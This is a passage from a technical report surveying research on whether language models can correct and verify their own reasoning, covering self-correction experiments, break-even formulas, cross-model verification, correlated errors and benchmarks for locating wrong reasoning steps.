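*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's accuracy on reasoning problems usually fell when it had to judge its answers without help. Self-correction would be expected to work better on these problems than on lists of names, because a model can redo a calculation, and several papers from 2023 reported large gains from having a model criticize and revise its own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that those gains depended on flaws in the experiments.

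### Letting the true answer decide when to stop

The procedure uses three prompts. The model answers the question, then receives the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and finally answers again based on the problems it found. One round takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five.

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on three datasets: 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 1,221 five-option questions about everyday life from CommonSenseQA, and 100 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts. The models answered the HotpotQA questions closed-book and were graded by exact match. GPT-3.5 answered every question, while GPT-4 answered a random sample of 200 from each of the two larger sets.

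Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the answer key during revision. Huang and colleagues first did the same, stopping the revision as soon as an answer was right. They then removed the key, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | True answer decides | Model decides, one round | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
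| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

With the answer key, revision can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so accuracy can only rise or stay level. Even random guessing can raise it. If a program tried two of the other four options at random whenever a CommonSenseQA answer was wrong, it would find the right one half the time. That would lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. GPT-4 would reach 91%, well above the 85.5% it got by self-correction.

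Without the answer key, the model has to recognize its own errors, and GPT-3.5 did so unreliably. In one problem, a host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter, then also multiplied by 0.75, and got $18. On review, it applied the reduction once and got the correct answer, $24. Another problem was to find the cost of 30 days of yogurt, at two yogurts a day and $5 for four. GPT-3.5 first gave the right answer, $75, but on review it reported a mistake and switched to a wrong answer.

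After two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 had kept its first answer on 74.7% of questions, and its changes made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Accuracy fell much more on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often seem relevant enough that the model may switch to one after being told its answer has problems. The HotpotQA results are weak evidence because one percentage point there represents a single question.

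After two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K, accuracy also fell from 91.5% to 90% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 62% to 36.5% for Llama 2 70B.

### The break-even condition

Let a be the model's starting accuracy, f the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers fixed) and b the harm rate (the share of right answers broken). By the net-change formula in the first section, a check helps only if

(1 − a)f > ab, or equivalently b < f × (1 − a)/a.

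GPT-3.5 scores 75.9% on GSM8K, so self-correction raises its accuracy only if b, the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones, is below about 32% of f, the share of wrong answers it fixes. GPT-4 scores 95.5%, so b must be below about 4.7% of f (0.045/0.955). At that accuracy, a check that fixed half of all wrong answers would help only if it spoiled less than about 2.4% of the right ones.

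GPT-4 initially answered 191 questions correctly and 9 incorrectly. After one round of self-correction it had 183 correct answers, so it changed at least 8 answers from right to wrong, and as many as 17 if it also corrected all 9 of its original errors.

### Equal computation and equal prompts

Self-correction uses extra calls to the model, so a fair test also compares it with other methods that use the same number of calls. The usual alternative is self-consistency, which here means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. It works when the correct answer recurs across attempts and the wrong answers vary.

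Huang and colleagues re-examined multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds on all of GSM8K. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses per question | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate using nine responses scored 6.3 points higher than a single answer but 5.2 points lower than a simple vote among nine answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works mostly as a roundabout way of voting. Voting helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. With independent errors, at least two of three answers would be right about 86% of the time, but the three-answer vote reached only 82.5%. Voting also needs short answers that a program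 can compare, so it can't be applied directly to a biography.

One round of ordinary self-correction uses three model calls, the same number as the smallest vote. Self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%, while the vote raised the accuracy of a slightly older version from 76.7% to 82.5%.

A weak first prompt can also make self-correction appear to help. In one test of Self-Refine, an early self-correction method, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly tell it to use all of them, but in the feedback step it had to look for missing ones. With GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53% to 61.1%. Huang and colleagues then added "includes ALL of the above concepts" to the first prompt. Coverage was 81.8% before any revision, and the same revision procedure lowered it to 75.1%.

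In their critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found similar faults across the literature. Some Self-Refine experiments put sample answers with wrong labels in the first prompt and correct instructions in the revision prompt. Studies that had models remove harmful content from their own text often hadn't told them to avoid it when first writing. Kamoi and colleagues argue that the first answer should be the best the model can give with the same resources as the checker, so if the checker can search the web, the model should be able to search it for the first answer too.

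By that standard, they found no major study up to May 2024 in which a model improved its own answers on general tasks through prompting alone. They allow exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. In the Game of 24, for example, combining four numbers to make 24 can be hard, but checking a solution takes seconds. They also count Chain-of-Verification's lists as an exception, since the model can check each name separately.

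Kamoi and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in finding errors, since models can usually fix an answer when they get reliable feedback. They also caution against drawing broad conclusions from the failures, because most studies, including Huang and colleagues', used simple feedback prompts. Training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples, did work. A later part of this report covers trained checking in mathematics.

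### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that Huang and colleagues had biased their models by telling them to "find problems", which implies that there are some. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems, it switched to "tropical forest" on the grounds that snakes live in other places too. It kept "field" when the prompt neutrally asked it to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one.

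Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. The break-even condition can be applied directly to their published counts. The "limit" in the table is the share of right answers that the check could change to wrong ones before its losses cancelled its gains.

| Model, test and wording | Right answers broken | Limit | Wrong answers fixed | Net change in right answers |
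|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA, "find problems" | 149 of 927 (16.1%) | 3.5% | 32 of 294 (10.9%) | −117 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA, neutral | 11 of 927 (1.2%) | 1.3% | 12 of 294 (4.1%) | +1 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K, "find problems" | 14 of 189 (7.4%) | 2.1% | 4 of 11 (36%) | −10 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K, neutral | 2 of 189 (1.1%) | 1.6% | 3 of 11 (27%) | +1 |

The neutral wording removed the harm, mainly because the model changed fewer of its answers. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 changed 224 answers with the biased wording and only 40 with the neutral wording. With the neutral wording, its accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, a gain of one question out of 1,221. Averaged over six datasets, the neutral prompts raised the accuracy of four models by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

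The largest gain was on HotpotQA, where GPT-3.5's score rose from 31% to 47%. The model was given the relevant passages, so this result isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' closed-book test. If Liu and colleagues also graded by exact match, some of the gain may come from revisions that changed an answer's wording to match the reference answer rather than correcting it.

The evidence on temperature is mixed. With the neutral prompt on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 gained 0.1 points at temperature 0 and lost 1.9 at temperature 1. Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, but they ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature 0, and both still lost accuracy. Wording and temperature together also do not explain GPT-3.5's 38-point loss, because Liu and colleagues used the biased wording at temperature 1 and found a loss of about 9 points. Liu and colleagues list a later release of GPT-3.5,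 which may account for the difference.

Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with a vote, and one of their results suggests that a method that uses less computation would do as well. When the first prompt did not ask for reasoning, a revision step that put reasons before the verdict raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.35% to 75.92%. Simply asking for reasoning in the first prompt also gave 75.92%.

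### What happens when a model keeps revising

If one round helps or harms, it's natural to ask what ten would do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that f and b stay the same from round to round. The accuracy after the next round is then

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

that is, the right answers that survive plus the wrong ones that the model fixes. Repeating this step t times gives

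accuracy after t rounds = L − (1 − b − f)^t × (L − a), where L = f/(f + b).

Since b + f is normally between 0 and 1, the middle term shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches L, whatever the model's starting accuracy. L is also the break-even point, because (1 − a)f > ab is equivalent to a < L. Revision therefore helps a model whose accuracy is below L and harms one above it.

Liu and colleagues' counts for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA show how much the prompt matters. With the "find problems" wording, L is about 40%, so the formula predicts that accuracy would fall from 76% to 66% after one round and 59% after two, eventually approaching 40%. With the neutral wording, L is 77.5%, so even unlimited rounds would add only 1.6 points.

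The formula also shows why results that rely on the answer key make self-correction look so effective. The key makes b zero, so L is 100% however poor the model is at fixing errors. A model that starts at 75.9% and fixes a tenth of its remaining errors in each round would reach 91.6% after ten rounds.

Yang and colleagues estimated f and b from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured results across various combinations of eight models and eight datasets. They also gave Llama-3-8B starting answers with accuracies from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. On GSM8K, asking it "Are you sure?" put L below its starting accuracy, so accuracy fell with each round.

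They write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". That is too strong, since the formula implies only a ceiling, whose height depends on the model, the task and the prompt. They measured these ceilings on models that were mostly small and are now old. Accuracy also doesn't approach L steadily in every run. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA and then recovered to 41.8%.

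### Models from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 result only partly holds for newer models. The best ones change far fewer right answers to wrong ones, so revision generally no longer lowers their accuracy, but there is still little evidence that it is worth the extra model calls.

Stav and colleagues used a similar sequence of answer, critique and revision at temperature 0 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the open-ended questions rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. It corrected 9% of its wrong answers and changed only 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, well below the 2.2% that would have cancelled the gain. With the "find problems" wording, GPT-4 had changed 7.4% of its right answers to wrong ones on much easier problems.

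DeepSeek V3.1 gained much more on the same questions, from 35.3% to 47%, but some of the gain may come from letting the model reason before answering. The first prompt described the model as "a precise short-answer engine" and told it to give the exact string or number, while the revision prompt invited reasoning. Stav and colleagues didn't include self-consistency either, so we can't tell from their data whether a vote would have done better.

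Four of their models also gained on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, after starting with scores between 9.5% and 16.5%. Scores that low are probably no better than guessing, and almost any change tends to help when nearly all the answers are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 34.2%, gained 1.2 points but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones.

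The effect of revision depends on the type of task, much as it did in 2023. Averaged over the five models, revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and 6.1 on multistep arithmetic, but lowered it by 3.4 on recognizing sarcasm and 4.3 on recommending films. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy each of 23 tasks was to check, and these ratings correlated at 0.65 with the gain from revision.

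Zhang's results for open models are harder to interpret. Revision lowered accuracy on GSM8K for 10 of 28 models, but many of the starting scores are implausibly low. Llama-3.1-70B began at 35.5%, when the older Llama 2 70B had scored 62% in Huang and colleagues' test. In the one ordinary run whose settings Zhang reports in full, the model had only 256 tokens for its answer, which may have cut off its working. (The 37-model study in the next section also covers newer open models.)

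The reasoning models in Zhang's study started with higher accuracy. Revision raised one DeepSeek model from 87.2% to 90.3% and Phi-4-reasoning from 95.5% to 95.9%, but lowered Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 92.5% to 92.2%. The last model corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers but made 31 of its 1,220 right answers wrong, a harm rate of 2.5% against a break-even rate of 2.2%. About half of its first attempts had run out of tokens before finishing, so the second pass gave it more time to reason as well as a chance to check.

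Huang and colleagues argued that the key to self-correction was preventing harmful changes. Zhang tried to do this with small classifiers that use signals such as the model's confidence in an answer to decide whether to revise it. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers that the classifier selected raised it to 86%. The approach was less useful on GSM8K, where the selection procedure chose always revising or never revising for 17 of the 28 models. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that every classifier was tested on questions it hadn't seen in training. Such a classifier also needs training questions with known answers, so a user can't get one just by asking a model to check itself.

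## Self-verification against checking by other models: a 37-model study

If a model often misses its own mistakes, another model that makes different ones might catch more of them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested this with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from nine benchmarks, then judged answers as correct or incorrect after writing out their reasoning.

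Lu and colleagues compared three arrangements. In self-verification, a model judges its own answers. In same-family verification, it judges answers from other sizes of the same model, as when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 checks the 8-billion-parameter version. In cross-family verification, it judges answers from a different family, such as Qwen3. The prompt always described the answer as a student's, so it didn't reveal when a model was judging its own work.

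### Verifier gain

The share of verdicts that are right is a poor measure of a verifier. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time and catches nothing. Lu and colleagues instead use verifier gain, which compares the accepted answers with all the answers. Let a be the accuracy of the model that answers (the solver), r the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and w its false acceptance rate. Then

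precision = ar / (ar + (1 − a)w)

verifier gain = precision − a.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the gain is precision minus the solver's accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so precision is 54/74, or 73%, and the gain is 13 points. If it instead accepts 80% of wrong answers, it lets through 32 of them, precision falls to 54/86, or 63%, and the gain is about 3 points. The gain is zero when the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

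The formula also gives the solver's accuracy if it keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Each attempt has probability ar of producing an accepted right answer and (1 − a)w of producing an accepted wrong one. If the verifier rejects the answer, the solver tries again with the same odds. With unlimited attempts, the chance of ending on a right answer is therefore ar / (ar + (1 − a)w), which is the precision.

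This holds exactly only if all questions are equally hard. Suppose a model always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong. With the first verifier above, the formula gives a precision of 64% and a gain of 14 points, but resampling leaves accuracy at 50% because every new answer to a question in the second half is also wrong. If the system withheld rejected answers instead of replacing them, 64% of the answers users saw would be correct. Verifier gain would then be the fall in the error rate among those answers, but the system would answer fewer questions.

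Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs, but the correlation doesn't show that the improvements were as large as predicted.

### Why models gained least from checking themselves

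Self-verification produced the smallest gains, same-family verification somewhat larger ones, and cross-family verification the largest. More accurate models were better at judging answers overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Training for reasoning widened this difference. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with their base versions, which lacked this training. Average accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. But the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification, while becoming more useful for checking answers from other model families.

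To test whether resemblance was responsible, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the written solutions were between pairs of models, drawn from a set of 12. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Greater similarity also went with a lower gain across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

The type of task mattered too, as it did in Stav and colleagues' tests. Gains were larger on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on commonsense, social-science and expert science questions, which take much the same knowledge to check as to answer. Gains were also smaller on matrix multiplication, probably because a model checking the product has to redo most of the arithmetic. Self-verification produced little gain on any of the tasks.

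The comparison between the three arrangements isn't entirely fair because a strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement. The table applies the formula to a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers.

| Solver's accuracy | Gain with 50% false acceptance | Gain with 80% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 60% | 13.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 80% | 7.8 points | 1.8 points |
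| 95% | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |

When a strong model verifies its own answers, it is checking the work of a strong solver. Its cross-family average also includes answers from many weaker solvers, whose mistakes may be easier to spot. Some of the advantage of cross-family checking may therefore come from the weaker solvers.

Some closely related models also have different family labels. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on output from its own reasoning model, and the study counts a base model and its trained version as different families. Treating such pairs as cross-family would tend to understate the benefit of using an unrelated model.

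Lu and colleagues also discarded any output without an answer in the required format. They capped outputs at 8,192 tokens, so a reasoning model could run out of tokens on a hard problem and have that attempt dropped instead of counted as wrong. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models.

### Checks that models make without being asked

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from a separate check because they have already checked their work. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The two older families also gained more from self-verification.

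This could also explain the higher false acceptance rates. Suppose a model's first attempts at 100 questions include 40 errors, and it finds and fixes 20 of them before finishing. The first check missed the other 20, so a second check of the same kind will probably miss most of them too. The model is now more accurate, but it accepts a larger share of its remaining wrong answers.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. It rests on a comparison of four families that also differ in accuracy and training. A keyword count can't distinguish a real check from a habit of writing "wait", and it would also flag a problem about people waiting for a bus. (Whether unprompted re-checks catch errors is a question for the next section.)

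A smaller study, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), had similar results. It measured how well models' verdicts on their own answers separated right from wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On school science questions, the score rose from about 0.77 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.89 for a 7-billion one. A DeepSeek reasoning model about the size of the larger Qwen was not a strong self-verifier. Self-verification can therefore be informative, but a result from one model family may not apply to another.

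### Medical images: a stricter test of shared error

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the problem of unequal solvers by having every model judge the same wrong answers. The study used six small models that can read images and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model judged the wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them, making 122,364 judgements in all. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the models were as judges and in how easy their mistakes were to accept.

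All six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own comparable errors.

Some of this is the models' general preference for their own answers. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own right answers, but the preference was on average 7 points stronger for wrong ones, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

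When the models judged only their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Hiding the first answer and asking the question again didn't help much, because the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. Chain-of-Verification also hides the draft, but it asks a narrower question. Jin and colleagues found that narrower questions helped here too. Their method, MirageCheck, compares the first answer with a fresh one and asks about a visible detail that would distinguish them. The model then describes that detail without seeing either answer, and a final step checks which answer the description supports.

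Averaged over the five datasets, MirageCheck cut the share of wrong answers accepted (false acceptance) from 73% to a still high 40%. The published scores imply that it also cut the share of right answers accepted from about 84% to 62%. With a starting accuracy of roughly 41%, these averages correspond to a worthwhile increase in verifier gain, from 3 points with the plain check to about 11.

The models had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and errors in reading images may be harder to notice than errors in text. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on everyday ones.

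### Different models can share the same mistakes

A second model can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined published answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Independent checkers may therefore become harder to find as models improve.

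Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a different family may not help much. If two models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation c, then

share of false claims both accept = pq + c × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10% of false claims, the share drops to 6.3%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared errors more than a less similar one.

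Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in this example, within and across families, using 15 open models. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. Another way of reading the models' judgements gave 8.4% and 8.9%. These results come from probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, so the models' written verdicts might differ. The models also judged fixed claims instead of each other's answers, so the results don't measure a model's tendency to accept its own mistakes.

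*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also found that a different model isn't necessarily a better reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6. A review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a fresh session. One review from each model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews, but this pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The gain over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

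The case for using several models looks stronger when each one solves the problem independently instead of reading a proposed answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B, which is larger than any model in Lu and colleagues' study, write 12 solutions to each problem. On 674 olympiad problems, picking the solution Qwen scored highest gave 62.2% accuracy, self-consistency gave 65.4%, and a vote among Qwen and three models from other developers gave 72.6%. Some of the vote's advantage may come from the other models being better at these problems.

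Even this vote can't catch an error that every model makes. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, but on none of 60 competition problems from AIME. Wrong answers are more likely to coincide on MMLU-Pro because its questions have only ten options.

### Is checking easier than answering?

Interest in self-verification rests partly on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the generation-verification gap. A model writes 128 answers to each question, scores them, and keeps those with good scores. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all of them. It resembles verifier gain, but answers are filtered within each question, so a model can't widen the gap just by rejecting its answers to hard questions.

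The gap depended heavily on the task. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B answered 8.8% correctly and filtering added 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. On trivia questions from Google searches, the 72B model answered 41.5% correctly and filtering added at most 0.3 points. In mathematics, larger models removed a greater share of their remaining errors.

That last result seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models gain little from checking themselves. But Song and colleagues tested only base models, from families that probably did little checking as they answered. In reasoning models, the first answer may already include some of the benefit of checking.

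Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a gap between recognizing and naming the right answer can exist for facts as well. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognize the right cure before they could name it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure declined faster than their ability to recognize it.

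GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on old basketball results. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time, but when someone else proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, its verifier gain would be 37 points.

The gain would almost certainly be smaller if models were checking their own errors. The experimenters created the wrong scores by altering the right ones, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it has already produced from memory. If GPT-5.4 accepted 70% of its own errors, about the rate in the medical-image study, the gain would fall from 37 points to 3. Davidson and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with music charts. Models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later.

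The findings are therefore compatible. When a person proposes the right answer, the model may recognize it even if it couldn't recall it. In self-verification, the model checks only answers it generates, so if the right one is never among them, even a good check can only reject the wrong ones.

A model's recognition of correct answers can also be out of date. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one as correct.

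## Finding wrong steps in a chain of reasoning

Most of the tests described so far graded a final answer or a model's verdict on one. But a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, and one early mistake can make every later number wrong, so measuring hallucination in reasoning requires grading the steps. To correct its own reasoning, a model also has to find where it went wrong.

### Right answers from wrong steps

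Suppose a cinema has 12 rows of 15 seats. Thirty seats are broken, the rest sell for $8 each, and the cinema keeps half of the money. The table shows three ways a model might work out how much the cinema keeps.

| Step | Correct | One mistake | Two mistakes that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the seats (12 × 15) | 180 | 170 | 170 |
| 2. Subtract the 30 broken ones | 150 | 140 | 150 |
| 3. Multiply by $8 | $1,200 | $1,120 | $1,200 |
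| 4. Take half | $600 | $560 | $600 |

In the "one mistake" column, only the first calculation is false, but it makes all four results wrong. In the last column, the model makes the same mistake and then also gets 170 − 30 wrong (it is 140). A grader that checks only the final answer fails the solution with one false calculation and passes the solution with two.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models reach the right answer through faulty steps. They collected step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems from twelve open models and had people with doctoral-level training mark the first wrong step in each solution, or mark the solution correct. They kept only solutions on which three annotators agreed, discarding about 30% and leaving 3,400. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% for school arithmetic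 (GSM8K), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems.

Some of these steps are not hallucinations, because the annotators also counted missing justifications, which leave a gap in an argument without stating anything false. Such gaps are probably common in olympiad solutions. The models were weaker than current ones. Still, on hard problems, a correct final answer was poor evidence that the working was sound.

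### Measures for steps

Several measures describe how well a checker handles worked solutions:

- **Recall:** the share of wrong solutions that the checker flags, or one minus the false acceptance rate.
- **Acceptance of right solutions:** the share of right solutions that the checker passes, also called specificity.
- **First-error accuracy:** the share of wrong solutions in which the checker names the exact step where the first error occurs.

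The last measure uses the first error because later steps are hard to label. In one ProcessBench problem, a model has to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and gets −28°. Its next step correctly equates the cosines of −28° and 28°, but leads towards 28° instead of the right answer, 152°. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether that step is wrong.

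ProcessBench combines two of these measures into one score:

F1 = 2 × first-error accuracy × acceptance / (first-error accuracy + acceptance).

This F1 differs from the one used for reading comprehension, which compares words. A checker that passes every solution scores 0, because its acceptance is 100% but its first-error accuracy is 0%. A checker that always marks the first step as wrong also scores 0, because it never accepts a solution.

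When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average F1, 87.9%, and GPT-4o had 61.9%. Today's leading models would probably do better, but recent papers mostly use the benchmark to compare specialized checkers. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tested a method meant to distinguish the step where an error begins from the step where it becomes visible. Across four underlying models, the method accepted 91–95% of the correct GSM8K solutions but correctly located the first error in only 68–81% of the wrong ones. Its F1 was about 79–87%, compared with 93.2% for o1-mini on the same problems.

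The difference between right answers and right steps also matters when researchers train checkers. Math-Shepherd, a step-grader, learned from labels that rated each step by how often solutions continuing from it reached the right final answer. Its average F1 was 31.5%. A grader that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels for each step scored 56.5%, but it started from a different model, which may explain some of the gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that the grader with large-scale training on step labels did best overall.

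Errors are harder to locate in longer tasks that involve tools such as web search. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged 76.7% of steps correctly on HotpotQA and 73.8% on GAIA, a harder set of tasks. Its accuracy at locating the first error fell much further, from 70.0% on HotpotQA to 53.2% on GAIA. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake in 45% of failed runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests.

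Such scores need a baseline, because errors often cluster near the start. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined 116 flawed runs and found that the first error came at the first step in 68.1% of them. A program that always picked the first step would therefore be right 68.1% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

### Can a model find its own first mistake?

In most of these tests, a model inspects someone else's work. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* instead tested eight open models on their own solutions to mathematics, science and commonsense problems. The prompt requires one step per paragraph, each with a single observation, calculation or deduction. A program numbers the steps. If a check rejects the answer, the model names the first wrong step, and the program deletes that step and everything after it. The model then continues from what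 remains.

In one problem, Qwen 2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It introduced a faulty method in step 3 but labeled step 4 as the error, so its second attempt kept the faulty method and failed too. It then labeled step 3 as the error, started again from step 2, and got the correct distance, 7.

For comparison, models also saw the same solutions as continuous text and had to quote the first mistake. Cutting the solution at the reported error left only sound steps in 65.5% of cases when models named a step number and 47.5% when they quoted. Much of this gap comes from the answer format. The program could use nearly all the step numbers but couldn't use 26.9% of the quotations, often because they didn't match the text. When both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed past the first error 25% of the time with numbers and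 30% with quotations, so numbering the steps helped these models find errors only a little.

These figures measure agreement with reference locations supplied by three Claude models, and all three agreed on only 68% of solutions. When the remaining steps were sound, a new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Some of that difference may arise because models find errors more easily in problems that are easier for them to solve.

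Before a model looks for a wrong step, it has to check whether its answer is wrong. The study compared two ways to make this check. In one, the model rereads its whole solution. In the other, it answers up to five questions it has written, with the solution hidden as in factored Chain-of-Verification, and then gives a verdict.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged, rereading | Wrong answers flagged, separate questions | Right answers accepted, rereading | Right answers accepted, separate questions |
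|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 77% | 54% | 43% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 76% | 77% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 43% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 35% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21% | 52% | 97% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43% | 46% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85% | 79% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| All | 55% | 59% | 89% | 89% |

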